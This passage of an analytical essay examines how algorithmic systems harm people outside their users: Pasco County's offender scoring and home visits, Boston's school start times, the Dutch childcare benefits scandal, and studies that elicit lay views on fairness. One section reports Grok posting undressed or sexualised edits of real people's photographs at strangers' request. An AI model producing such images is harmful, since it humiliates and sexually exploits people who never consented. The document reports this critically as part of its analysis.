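| Arrest for grand theft or most drug offences | 2 |
| Suspicion of any of the above, without an arrest | Half the points |
| Any other offence | 1 |
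| Missed court date or probation violation | Extra, amount not stated |
| Appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim | Extra, amount not stated |
| Active gang membership | 10% added to the total |

A teenager with two arrests for breaking into cars, whom police also suspect of a third break-in, scores 3 + 3 + 1.5 = 7.5 points, or 8.25 if the office considers him a gang member. Analysts then reviewed the high scorers by hand and chose 100 people. The formula is not machine learning, because people chose the weights, but it served much the same purpose as a pretrial risk score. It ranked people by expected offending, and officials acted on the ranking.

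The people on the list were decision subjects, and their parents, sisters, landlords and friends were peripheral. The formula did not account for how a police visit would affect those peripheral people. Analysts did treat relatives as a source of risk when compiling a separate list of at-risk pupils, for which they recorded whether a member of the child's household had been in prison.

Deputies had to see every active prolific offender at least once a quarter and often went far more frequently. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), reports more than 12,500 checks in five years. Deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old, Rio Wojtecki, at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a state probation officer. One night, when only his older sisters were home, a deputy threatened to cite one of them, a 19-year-old, for missing house numbers unless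 she let deputies search for him.

Four residents sued in March 2021. Three had sons on the list, and the fourth, Dalanea Taylor, had been on it herself. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, set out their allegations in *Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021). Robert Jones said he sometimes came home to find as many as 18 deputies outside, banging on the windows while his young daughters hid under a bed. Deputies arrested him five times in about six months without obtaining a conviction, and the family left the county. Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, received $3,000 in fines for missing house numbers, long grass and building materials in her yard.

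Tammy Heilman was fined $2,500 for keeping chickens. Deputies arrested her twice, the second time for opening a screen door into a deputy, and she said she spent 76 days in jail. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote that she served no sentence and was on probation for a few months. Both accounts may be true, since McGrory and Bedi report that she was held without bail until she accepted a plea deal.

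### What the parents told the deputies

The parents had information that the analysts apparently lacked. Sheila Smith's son was under house arrest at his grandmother's home in another county, and she told deputies this on their fifth visit. The dispatch log that McGrory and Bedi examined records at least three more visits. Deegan often told deputies that she did not know where her son was and would call the police if she found out. Taylor had left prison and said she had stopped offending. Deputies wrote down that she was staying out of trouble, but they also told a family friend that they would keep checking on her for a "couple of years".

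The sheriff's office consulted families thousands of times, in the sense that deputies asked about friends, whereabouts and relationships and put the answers into the system. But when parents asked them to stop visiting, the deputies replied that the programme required the visits. The plaintiffs allege that nobody could contest a place on the list or ask to come off it. Better interviews would have made little difference unless families' answers could end the visits.

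The sheriff's office probably also knew about the effect on families. The Institute for Justice alleges that harassing relatives was official policy and custom. In its manual, the office warned that its strategy would fail "if the offender does not feel the pressure". That warning does not mention families, so the evidence about them comes from other sources. While driving Heilman to jail, a deputy explained on camera that when people living at a house commit crimes, the office wants every violation there enforced. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told McGrory and Bedi that his captain wanted visits aggressive enough to make targets move away, and that his team harassed relatives and associates too.

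*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the plaintiffs' law firm, quotes an email in which a deputy said the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year, and his supervisor praised him for it. If that was the aim, a mother's complaint to the office that the visits were unbearable would have been evidence that they were working.

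### The sheriff's account and the settlement

The sheriff's office rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Florida Sheriff Accused of Violating Civil Rights through Intel Program*, it denied running a predictive policing programme, saying it selected people by their criminal history. In longer replies, published in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, it credited the approach with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, defended the citations as ordinary enforcement in a county with serious housing problems, and said that any breach of procedure by Rodgers was his own responsibility. Rodgers was suing the office at the time, which is a reason for some caution about his testimony, but the emails and video are harder to discount.

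The crime figures are inconclusive. The newspaper found that property crime had fallen at similar rates in the area's other large jurisdictions. The sheriff's office replied that several of these also practised intelligence-led policing, but most of them told the newspaper they did not use algorithms to choose people.

In August 2024 the judge ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. Because the evidence conflicted, he left it to a trial to decide whether the office had a custom of violating the plaintiffs' rights. Some deputies had apologised for the checks, and some plaintiffs had seemed at ease. Deputies had also come to the plaintiffs' homes after calls about crime, and Deegan had once called them herself about her son.

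The case never reached trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), signed that December, the parties stated that checks at the plaintiffs' homes had gone beyond the ordinary licence to knock on a door, "directly and substantially" interfered with family association, and interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty. The sheriff promised not to bring the programme back, and a sheriffs' insurance fund paid $105,000. The sheriff denied liability in the same document. The plaintiffs' lawyers call the agreement an admission of constitutional violations. The sheriff's office, in a statement printed in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it would never apologise. The fairest reading is that the sheriff conceded what happened at these four people's homes, in terms taken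 from constitutional law, without accepting legal responsibility.

Asking families at the start could have produced a different programme. Two parents told McGrory and Bedi that they were having trouble with their children and appreciated the deputies, and a third did not mind the visits. The other 21 families called the tactics unhelpful or unbearable. A sheriff who wanted fewer burglaries could have used both answers, for example by visiting only with a parent's agreement. Nocco could also have found an alternative without consulting anyone in Pasco, because neighbouring Pinellas County already ran a narrower scheme. It was for teenagers on court-ordered supervision who had at least five felony arrests in a year, and it took social workers along.

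The office also dropped the scoring without ruling out visits. In January 2023 it started a new programme for "focused offenders". The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that this programme uses no objective scoring and still permits checks, though not random ones, so a family being visited might not notice that the algorithm was gone.

### Boston's school timetable

School districts save money by staggering start times, so that one bus can serve a school that starts at 7:15 and then another that starts at 8:30. In Boston, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to plan the routes, and in 2017 their algorithm cut the fleet by 7%, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The district then used their work to choose start times too.

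The plan had a good aim, since teenagers learn better when school starts later. It would have raised the share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at or after 8 a.m. from 27% to more than 94% (Associated Press, 2017). To keep bus costs down, the district had to give many younger children earlier start times. Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported on the radio station WBUR that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times and that some elementary schools would start at 7:15 a.m.

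The district commissioned and used the optimiser, but parents would have had to fit their working day around the start times it produced. If a school day lasts six and a half hours, a 7:15 start ends at 1:45, and a parent who works until five needs more than three hours of childcare. Parents protested that the plan would shift the cost of after-school programmes onto them, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). One father, quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, said a two o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, a paper mainly about child welfare screening, add that the design did not account for the burden on families with children at different schools,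 especially lower-income parents with inflexible hours.

According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), civil rights groups and Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, joined the parents. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December, about two weeks after announcing them, and wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

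Chang's explanation is believable, because the district had nothing to gain from unhappy parents and promised to gather wider input before trying again. A planner can also fairly easily forbid any elementary school from finishing before 2:30, run the program again and see how many more buses the city would need. Parents could probably have supplied that limit if they had been asked early enough. But the conflict would have remained, because somebody would still have had to pay for the buses, accept later finishes elsewhere or leave teenagers with early starts.

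The developers' defence is that the old way of choosing start times also harms people. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, argue that without such tools districts fall back on ad hoc methods that can be expensive, inequitable and bad for students' health. Chang likewise said that the existing timetable still contained "institutional inequities". This is a good reason not to count the withdrawal as a simple victory for excluded people. The families who stood to lose from the new times had an obvious reason to protest, but their protest left in place a problem that teenagers who were half asleep at 7:30 had lived with for years.

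According to UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*, Delarue later drew on lessons from Boston when working on start times in San Francisco. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* describes a later reform whose researchers recommend involving families early. Most of the nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether earlier consultation would have saved Boston's plan, because the schedule and the place were different.

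### Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands the state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement afterwards. Over more than a decade, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far more money back than was reasonable. An algorithm was responsible for only part of the affair, though people often describe it as an algorithmic scandal.

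From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

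Once a parent was selected, the outcome depended on the law and on officials. Under the "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed ministers and the tax authority. It also blamed parliament for passing such harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it for years. The highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation only in October 2019. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents had their files opened, but those parents would still have faced the same demand for repayment.

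Some parents were harmed without the model's involvement. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), the National Ombudsman investigated 232 families whose benefits the office had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. Officials had treated the whole group as suspect before establishing what each family had done.

The parents were decision subjects, but the harm also reached their partners and children, who had not applied for anything. Families lost homes and relationships because of the debts. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,675 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021. When the agency compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the benefits affair had made child protection measures more likely. That comparison can't rule out an effect in individual families, and it doesn't measure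 how the debts affected children who stayed at home.

Many parents told the office that they had paid their share, that they had already sent the documents, or that the form was confusing, but their objections went unanswered for months or years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly towards parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A parents' panel might have got the nationality indicator removed if anyone had told its members about it. The panel seems less likely to have changed the repayment rule, given that an in-house lawyer had failed and politicians were demanding tougher action on benefit fraud.

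The government offered compensation to parents first and to their children and former partners later. At the end of 2020 it promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. A scheme for children followed in late 2022, paying between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on age, and a €10,000 payment for former partners came after that. The state was still assessing parents' actual losses in 2025, more than five years after the cabinet had accepted that they were victims.

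### Photographs of people who never used Grok

The last case concerns people with no connection to the product. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show the person in a bikini or less. Grok posted the altered picture publicly, often beneath the original. This could happen to someone who had no Grok account, or even no X account if somebody else had posted the photograph.

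On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, citing reports that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of adults and sexualised images of children. The European Commission opened its own two weeks later, and said that the risks appeared to have materialised and exposed people in the EU to serious harm. Opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law, but the company's response leaves little doubt that its tool produced such images, which matters more here than whether X met its legal duties. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

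It was obvious without a workshop that a woman would want the tool to refuse a stranger's request to undress her picture in front of her colleagues. "Nudify" apps had been doing the same thing for years, and San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of several in 2024. People who had been through it could still have helped with details, such as how fast a picture spreads before anyone answers a complaint, or how to report an image without having an account. The company announced a block within weeks once regulators were involved, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for releasing the feature without one.

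### Overlooked harm and intended harm

A harm is overlooked when the makers did not foresee it and would have wanted to avoid it, and intended when it is part of how the system is supposed to work. The harm in Boston is close to overlooked, and the harm in Pasco is close to intended if the plaintiffs and the former deputies are right. The Dutch repayments and the Grok pictures fit neither category very well and are probably best described as tolerated harms. Nobody in The Hague set out to ruin innocent parents, and presumably nobody at xAI wanted to humiliate particular women, but people in charge had good reason to expect the harm, or had received a clear warning of it, and carried on.

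Martin and colleagues' remedy gives makers knowledge, so it suits harms they have overlooked. If makers tolerate a harm, the people affected also need a way to force a response, and if makers intend it, consulting those people may even help the makers inflict it more effectively. Pasco's deputies used what they learned from families to find more people to visit.

The kinds are hard to tell apart by what the makers did once they knew. Boston changed course before any child had caught an earlier bus, but it was also facing angry parents and a hostile council president. In Pasco, the number of checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. The drop followed the newspaper investigation and the lawsuit, but the sheriff's office attributed it to staff shortages and a new focus on fentanyl, and the judge warned against assuming that the lawsuit caused it. The makers in the four cases never reversed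 themselves quietly, at their own expense, because an affected person had explained something to them. Such reversals may well happen, but they would rarely lead to a lawsuit or a headline, so a collection of case reports would miss them.

The same selection problem prevents anyone from estimating how common these harms are. The Pasco sheriff's office complained that the Tampa Bay Times had found only seven people with complaints about code citations among 12,000 checks, or 0.06%. That calculation is wrong because it divides people by visits, and deputies had visited about 200 addresses more than ten times each. But the underlying objection is reasonable, because the reporters went to dozens of the most visited addresses and interviewed 24 families. The 21 unhappy ones therefore do not show that seven in eight listed families felt harassed. Estimating that share would require a random sample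 of households from the whole list, including those that deputies visited once a quarter and otherwise left alone.

These four cases are enough to refute a maker's claim that a score affects only the person scored, or that a tool affects only its user. They are much weaker evidence of what inclusion would have changed, because nobody ran the Pasco programme or the Dutch benefits office again with parents involved in the design. Even the guess that Boston's parents would have asked for the school day to end later rests on complaints about a completed plan. People reacting to a timetable that threatens their jobs may want something different from what they would have proposed at the outset, if asked what a fair school day looks like.

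## Interviews and experiments on what people consider fair

Researchers have also asked people what would be fair without waiting for a product to cause harm. Their studies use elicitation, a structured way of drawing out people's views, and a few feed the answers directly into a model. Such a study could come closer than a case report to showing what inclusion changes, because researchers can run the model with and without the answers. These studies are usually weakest in their choice of participants.

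### Three definitions of a fair score

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Three common ones concern groups, such as families of different races. Unawareness means that the model does not use the group as an input. Statistical parity (called demographic parity in the lending study) means that the model flags the same share of each group. Equalized odds means that, among people who really are high risk, the model flags the same share of each group, and likewise among people who are not.

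Suppose a child welfare office receives 100 reports about families in each of two groups, and a model marks some of them as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk families | 20 | 40 |
| High-risk families flagged | 15 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Low-risk families | 80 | 60 |
| Low-risk families flagged | 20 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| All families flagged | 35 | 45 |

This model satisfies equalized odds but fails statistical parity, because it flags 35% of families in group A and 45% in group B. The office could flag 40 families in each group by adding five low-risk families from A and dropping five low-risk families from B. It would then wrongly flag 31% of the low-risk families in A and 17% in B, which breaks equalized odds.

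Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. The share of a group that the model flags is

t · b + f · (1 − b)

where b is the share of the group at high risk, t is the share of high-risk families that the model flags and f is the share of low-risk families that it flags by mistake. If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between the shares flagged is (t − f)(b_B − b_A), which here is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same underlying risk or if the model can't tell high risk from low.

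Unawareness guarantees neither of the other two. A postcode can stand in for race, and Impact Pro left race out but still ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones. Unawareness can also stop a model from correcting for biased data. If neighbours report families in group B more readily, three earlier reports are weaker evidence against a family in B than against one in A, but a model without group as an input cannot directly allow for this. A weakness of equalized odds is that an office never knows who is "really" high risk. It can only compare predictions with its own records, which may be biased.

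### Asking about Allegheny County's screening tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a model of this kind, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When a teacher or relative calls the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener looks the family up in the county's records. The screener also sees a risk score that the tool computes from records of earlier child welfare cases, crime and public assistance. Staff then close the report or send it for investigation, which can lead to services for the family or to the removal of the child. The screeners are the tool's users, and the parents and children are decision subjects. Critics object that government records cover poor families more fully than others, so poverty itself can raise a family's risk score.

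Cheng and colleagues developed a method for learning what people without technical training consider fair in such a tool. They interviewed 12 people by video for about 90 minutes each, asking them to think aloud as they worked through artificial cases based on the county's data.

The interviews began with 14 pairs of cases, shown without the model's predictions. For each pair, participants said whether one child should have priority or both should get the same classification. The first pairs differed in a single respect, such as the child's age, and later ones in several. The interviewers also asked whether each of the three criteria was right for five attributes: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, the family's use of public assistance and the alleged abuser's gender. Participants then saw random pairs with the predictions and pointed out any they thought unfair.

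Next, a similarity view arranged all the cases by their distance from one chosen case. The distance between cases p and q is

d = √( Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

where qᵢ − pᵢ is their difference on feature i and wᵢ is the weight that the participant gives that feature. Someone who sets the weight on race to zero treats two families that differ only in race as identical. If two families are close together but have different predictions, the model may be unfair by that participant's own standard. Finally, a group view showed the model's error rates for whichever groups the participant wanted to compare.

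### Eight students and four parents

Participants supported equalized odds in 66.7% of their answers, statistical parity in 43.3% and unawareness in 41.7%. Each percentage is out of 60 answers, because 12 people each answered for five attributes. Each person gave the same answer on equalized odds for all five attributes, so eight of the 12 supported it. Its lead over statistical parity is equivalent to about three people's answers. Support for unawareness depended on the attribute. Half the participants wanted the model to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore the child's age. Those who wanted it to consider age often reasoned that a very young child can't tell anyone what is happening.

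People who gave the same answer did not always mean the same thing. On statistical parity, some thought they were being asked whether equal rates are enough for fairness, others thought they were being asked whether fairness requires equal rates, and others whether someone should force the model to produce them. One parent rejected parity throughout because balancing the rates on purpose seemed like manipulation. Many supporters of equalized odds also refused to make the model less accurate for one group, though that may be the only way to achieve equalized odds. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what participants would have accepted in a real design.

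All 12 participants agreed on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. Cheng and colleagues emphasise this lack of unanimity, but unanimity is a demanding standard. If each person independently had a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, all 12 would still agree on only 28% of pairs. A majority agreed on 11 of the 14, and most participants treated cases equally when they differed only in race or gender. Participants split most clearly over age, with six giving priority to the younger child and five treating the two children equally.

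The participants' backgrounds matter more than these numbers. Eight were social work students, five of whom had some experience of the job, and four were parents recruited through the researchers' social media and parent groups. None took part as a member of a family that the county had investigated. One student wanted families of colour to have priority because they most need help, but in this system priority brings an investigation and possibly the loss of a child. A mother who had been investigated might have looked at the same facts about race and asked the county to flag fewer of these families. Cheng and colleagues found no difference between the students' and parents' answers, but the study could not show whether investigated parents would have answered differently from both groups.

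### From answers to constraints on a model

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, turned people's judgements about pairs of individuals into rules that a model has to follow. They reasoned that people often cannot define fairness but can recognise it in a particular case. For two defendants X and Y, a participant can require the model to treat them the same, to treat X at least as well as Y, or to treat Y at least as well as X, or can set no requirement.

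Suppose a participant says that Y should be treated at least as well as X. If h is the probability that the model gives a defendant a favourable prediction, this answer becomes

h(X) − h(Y) ≤ γ + α

where γ is a tolerance that applies to every pair and α is any further violation that the algorithm allows for this pair. A second rule limits the total:

(1/N) Σ w α ≤ η

where N is the number of comparisons, w is the share of participants who hold the view in question and η is the budget for violations. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model within these limits.

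If X gets a favourable prediction 80% of the time, Y gets one 50% of the time and γ is 0.1, then α has to be 0.2. This violation adds 0.18 to the sum when nine participants in ten hold the view, but only 0.02 when one in ten does. The algorithm can therefore override a lone participant for a ninth of the penalty, even if that participant is the only one whose brother has been in jail.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 random pairs of defendants from Florida records that ProPublica had gathered to analyse COMPAS. Some students' constraints allowed large gains in fairness with slightly more error, while others forced the model towards random guessing. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, they could keep the most accurate model by violating roughly a quarter of them. The easiest constraints to drop are those that few people share, so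 in a real consultation it would be important to know whose they were.

The students were not affected by COMPAS, and the researchers warned against using the students' answers to change it. The study shows that people's answers can be used to alter a model, but it did not include any peripheral stakeholders.

The method also records only comparisons. Jung and colleagues cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that police at a campus protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone. Similarly, a defendant's family who thought that neither X nor Y should be in jail could ask only for equal treatment, and the model could meet that request by recommending jail for both. Some workshops have let participants question whether to make predictions at all, but here the researchers had already decided to make them.

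### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had participants design a working allocation system. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive it there. Because dispatchers had chosen by convenience, 70% of donations had gone to 20% of the organisations.

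The 23 participants were staff of the charity, staff of recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these answers to estimate weights β for each person, so that a recipient with features x gets the score βᵀx. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Ten of them decided that the learned model represented them better, and five chose their own rules.

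When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With m organisations, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. A dispatcher sees the 12 organisations with the most points and makes the final decision.

Most participants did not want equal votes. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about five times the vote of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants favoured the staff because staff know the whole operation.

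The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared it with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are improvements on every measure, but they do not isolate the effect of participation. *WeBuildAI* compares the system with dispatchers and with random allocation, but not with an algorithm designed by staff alone. Part of the old inequality came from dispatchers remembering the places they had used recently, and any algorithm would correct that. Participation probably made some difference, because staff put most weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight across nearly all the factors. Running only the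 three staff models on the same donations would have shown how much difference participation made.

Participation also corrected the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. Several volunteers gave as much weight to recipients' needs. One staff member said she had probably been hearing only from those who complained. Martin and colleagues predict that makers' causal theories will have gaps of this sort, although here the missing knowledge came from people who already worked with the service.

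The clients who eat the food had no vote, though staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers had also interviewed some clients in an earlier study that supplied the list of factors. A client might still have wanted something the list left out, such as food that arrives when people with jobs can collect it.

### Whether the answers are stable, informed and disinterested

It makes little sense to build people's answers into a product if they would answer differently next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a test in which participants decided which patient should get the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeated a scenario across sessions, and examined whether participants' way of deciding changed as well as their answers.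 Some participants' preferences changed because they came to consider fewer factors.

How a designer should handle a change in a participant's answers depends on why they changed. Averaging several sessions should cancel out some of the error if she was tired and answered carelessly, but if she thought about the matter and changed her mind, it would mix her considered view with one she has given up. Most elicitation studies question people only once, so researchers cannot tell these cases apart.

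People's answers can also depend on how they are asked. One of the charity's staff in Pittsburgh focused on travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favoured poverty and income. She eventually chose the model trained on her comparisons. A researcher who had used only one method might have mistaken the resulting policy for her settled view.

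A model may not capture even a stable view well. In *WeBuildAI*, the models that learned to vote on people's behalf were tested on 50 new comparisons. They matched the answers of the 14 people tested 83% of the time on average, but the figure ranged from 56%, little better than chance, to 94%.

It is harder to measure how informed the answers were. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said it was difficult to compare families who differed in many ways, and some invented stories to fill gaps in the records. One student pointed out that receiving public assistance could mean a family was struggling or that it was getting the support it needed. Her comment is useful to a designer even though she could not resolve the ambiguity. But the missing facts were mostly about families' circumstances, so families who had been investigated might have found the same cases easier to interpret.

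There is little evidence on how self-interest affects what people consider fair. Donors in Pittsburgh gave donors the least say, and volunteers did not simply vote for shorter drives. This is reassuring, but the volunteers risked only a few extra miles and had already chosen to give time to charity. The undergraduates had nothing to gain from a lenient or harsh COMPAS. We can't predict from these results how people would answer if a cut-off decided whether their own son was released.

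Excluding people with a stake would make the answers look more impartial, but it would also exclude those who know most about the harm. It might be better to ask defendants' families and crime victims separately what they consider fair and why, then see which judgements they share despite their different interests. If both groups thought it unfair to count an arrest that led to no conviction, a designer could hardly dismiss that view as self-serving.

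### What happens to a small group when people disagree

Once a designer has the answers, someone must decide how to combine them. For example, a county might ask 20 residents what share of defendants its pretrial score should label high risk. Seventeen might say 30%, while the other three, who are relatives of people in jail, say 5%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 26% |
| Median, or majority vote | 30% |
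| Borda rule, with 5%, 15% and 30% as options | 30% |
| Majority vote with six votes for each relative | 5% |
| Veto for either side | No agreement, so current practice continues |

Averaging the answers gives the relatives a small effect on the result and an incentive to exaggerate. Using the median removes that incentive, but it also removes their influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based rules for setting thresholds because they limit the effect of outliers and strategic voting. This is sensible when an extreme answer is a tactic or a mistake, but it is a serious drawback when the answer reflects extreme harm.

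Bachmann and colleagues apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences, to all of AI development. One of the theory's most basic requirements is anonymity, which means treating all voters alike. They doubt that this suits AI, since some people are affected much more than others and may deserve more weight. In the example, each relative needs six votes to prevail, but we can't tell from the method whether six is right. Bachmann and colleagues would leave the weights to a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. But a council drawn from the same 20 residents would have the same 17-to-3 majority. The Pittsburgh participants, who set their own weights, gave the most to those who ran the service, and weighting people by their knowledge of an operation tends to disadvantage anyone outside it.

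Another standard, Pareto efficiency, rules out an option only if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. It does not help the relatives, because any reduction from 30% makes the other 17 less satisfied. Proportionality is more promising. It requires that a group with 15% of the stakeholders can influence at least 15% of decisions. This suits a food charity, which makes hundreds of decisions, so a group that loses one can win another. But a county may choose its target variable only once in several years, and winning a later decision doesn't undo the month a child has already spent without a parent.

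Deliberation could help more, because the three relatives can give reasons that may change the other 17 people's minds. In *Fairness*, Curto and Comim (2023) propose that everyone affected by a system, or their representatives, should agree on what fairness requires before development starts and revisit the agreement throughout. If they conclude at the first stage that the system is unnecessary, nobody should build it. This would let the county's residents choose court reminders instead of a score, which none of the voting methods in the table allows.

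Curto and Comim have not tested the process in practice. They recognise that powerful participants may undervalue what vulnerable groups say, and leave the development team to manage this, with outside advice if necessary. The team works for the company, so it may not be best placed to do this. Curto and Comim also require the outcome to meet demographic parity at a minimum, whatever the participants agree. Half of Cheng and colleagues' participants did not think that fairness required demographic parity for race. A fixed minimum protects a small group from being outvoted, but the designers of the process then decide part of what counts as fair before the participants discuss it.

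A veto gives the strongest protection, and works well if only one small group faces serious harm. In the pretrial case, crime victims may also face serious harm, and if both they and the relatives can block a proposal, whoever prefers the present arrangement gets it by default. A narrower version would let each group set conditions in advance. Bachmann and colleagues suggest stakeholders could agree on tests a finished system must pass before anyone uses it. Relatives might insist on a maximum rate of needless detention, and victims on a maximum rate of missed violent offences. If no model could meet both limits, the county would find out before relying on the score and could look for an alternative to scoring.

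Bachmann and colleagues add a more modest requirement, called participation, that nobody should end up worse off for having stated a preference. They point out that a system could use people's stated preferences against them to pursue its own objective. Something very close to this happened to the families in Pasco County, whose answers gave deputies more people to visit.

### Research on fairness without the borrowers

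The findings from all these methods depend on who gets asked. Kiva, an American non-profit, lets people lend as little as $25 towards loans for borrowers in 79 countries. Its website recommends loans to lenders, which affects whose loan gets funded. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops on what would make these recommendations fair. All nine participants were Kiva employees, who spoke for the borrowers and lenders they dealt with.

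The Kiva employees raised several points in borrowers' interests. One worried that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face would attract money for reasons unrelated to need. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. The researchers chose employees partly because they understand the trade-offs and will decide what Kiva does next. That is a reasonable basis for designing an internal dashboard.

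Some Kiva employees proposed judging fairness to borrowers by what lenders do. They argued that if more lenders come back, Kiva can fund more borrowers later. That may be true for borrowers as a whole, but it doesn't help a farmer whose loan expires unfunded because returning lenders prefer other kinds of loan. The workshops' most popular indicators included the number of returning lenders and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. A borrower might have chosen different indicators, or asked why she had to publish her photograph at all.

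Borrowers dropped out for practical reasons, much as other affected people did in the earlier studies:

| Study | Who answered | Who was missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Social work students and parents | Parents in contact with the county's system, and children | Ethical concerns |
| Jung and colleagues | Undergraduates | Defendants and prisoners | Difficulty of reaching them |
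| Lee and colleagues | Charity and recipient staff, volunteers, donors | People who eat the food | Little knowledge of the process, and no contact details for privacy reasons |
| Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues | Kiva employees | Borrowers and lenders | Logistics, language and ethics for borrowers, privacy for lenders |

Each reason is understandable, and nobody in these studies seems to have wanted to silence anyone. But what makes people peripheral to a product, such as distance, poverty, youth or detention, also makes them hard to recruit. Ethics rules meant to protect vulnerable people from intrusive questions can also keep their answers out of the results. Researchers still need to check an employee's account of what borrowers want, like a simulated respondent's answer, against what borrowers say.

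Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest reaching borrowers through local partners or community organisations in future. Kiva's lending partners already help borrowers apply, so they could ask them a few questions at little extra cost. But borrowers may hesitate to criticise the institution that arranges their loans, so a community group with no say over their credit would probably get franker answers.

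## Workshops on what affected people think the problem is

The fairness studies mostly took a system's purpose as given and asked people how it should treat one case or group compared with another. In four other projects, researchers let people say what they thought the problem was or where a system could go wrong. The participants' answers often differed from the makers'. Nobody has shown that these projects changed a product, although one of the products later changed in a way some participants might have welcomed.

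### Counting people treated instead of illnesses detected

Martin and colleagues recommend community based system dynamics for this kind of work because it aims both to collect what participants know and to enable them to build models on their own. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) tried the method on software that helps doctors diagnose illness. Donald Martin, who had proposed using the method in machine learning, was one of the four researchers.

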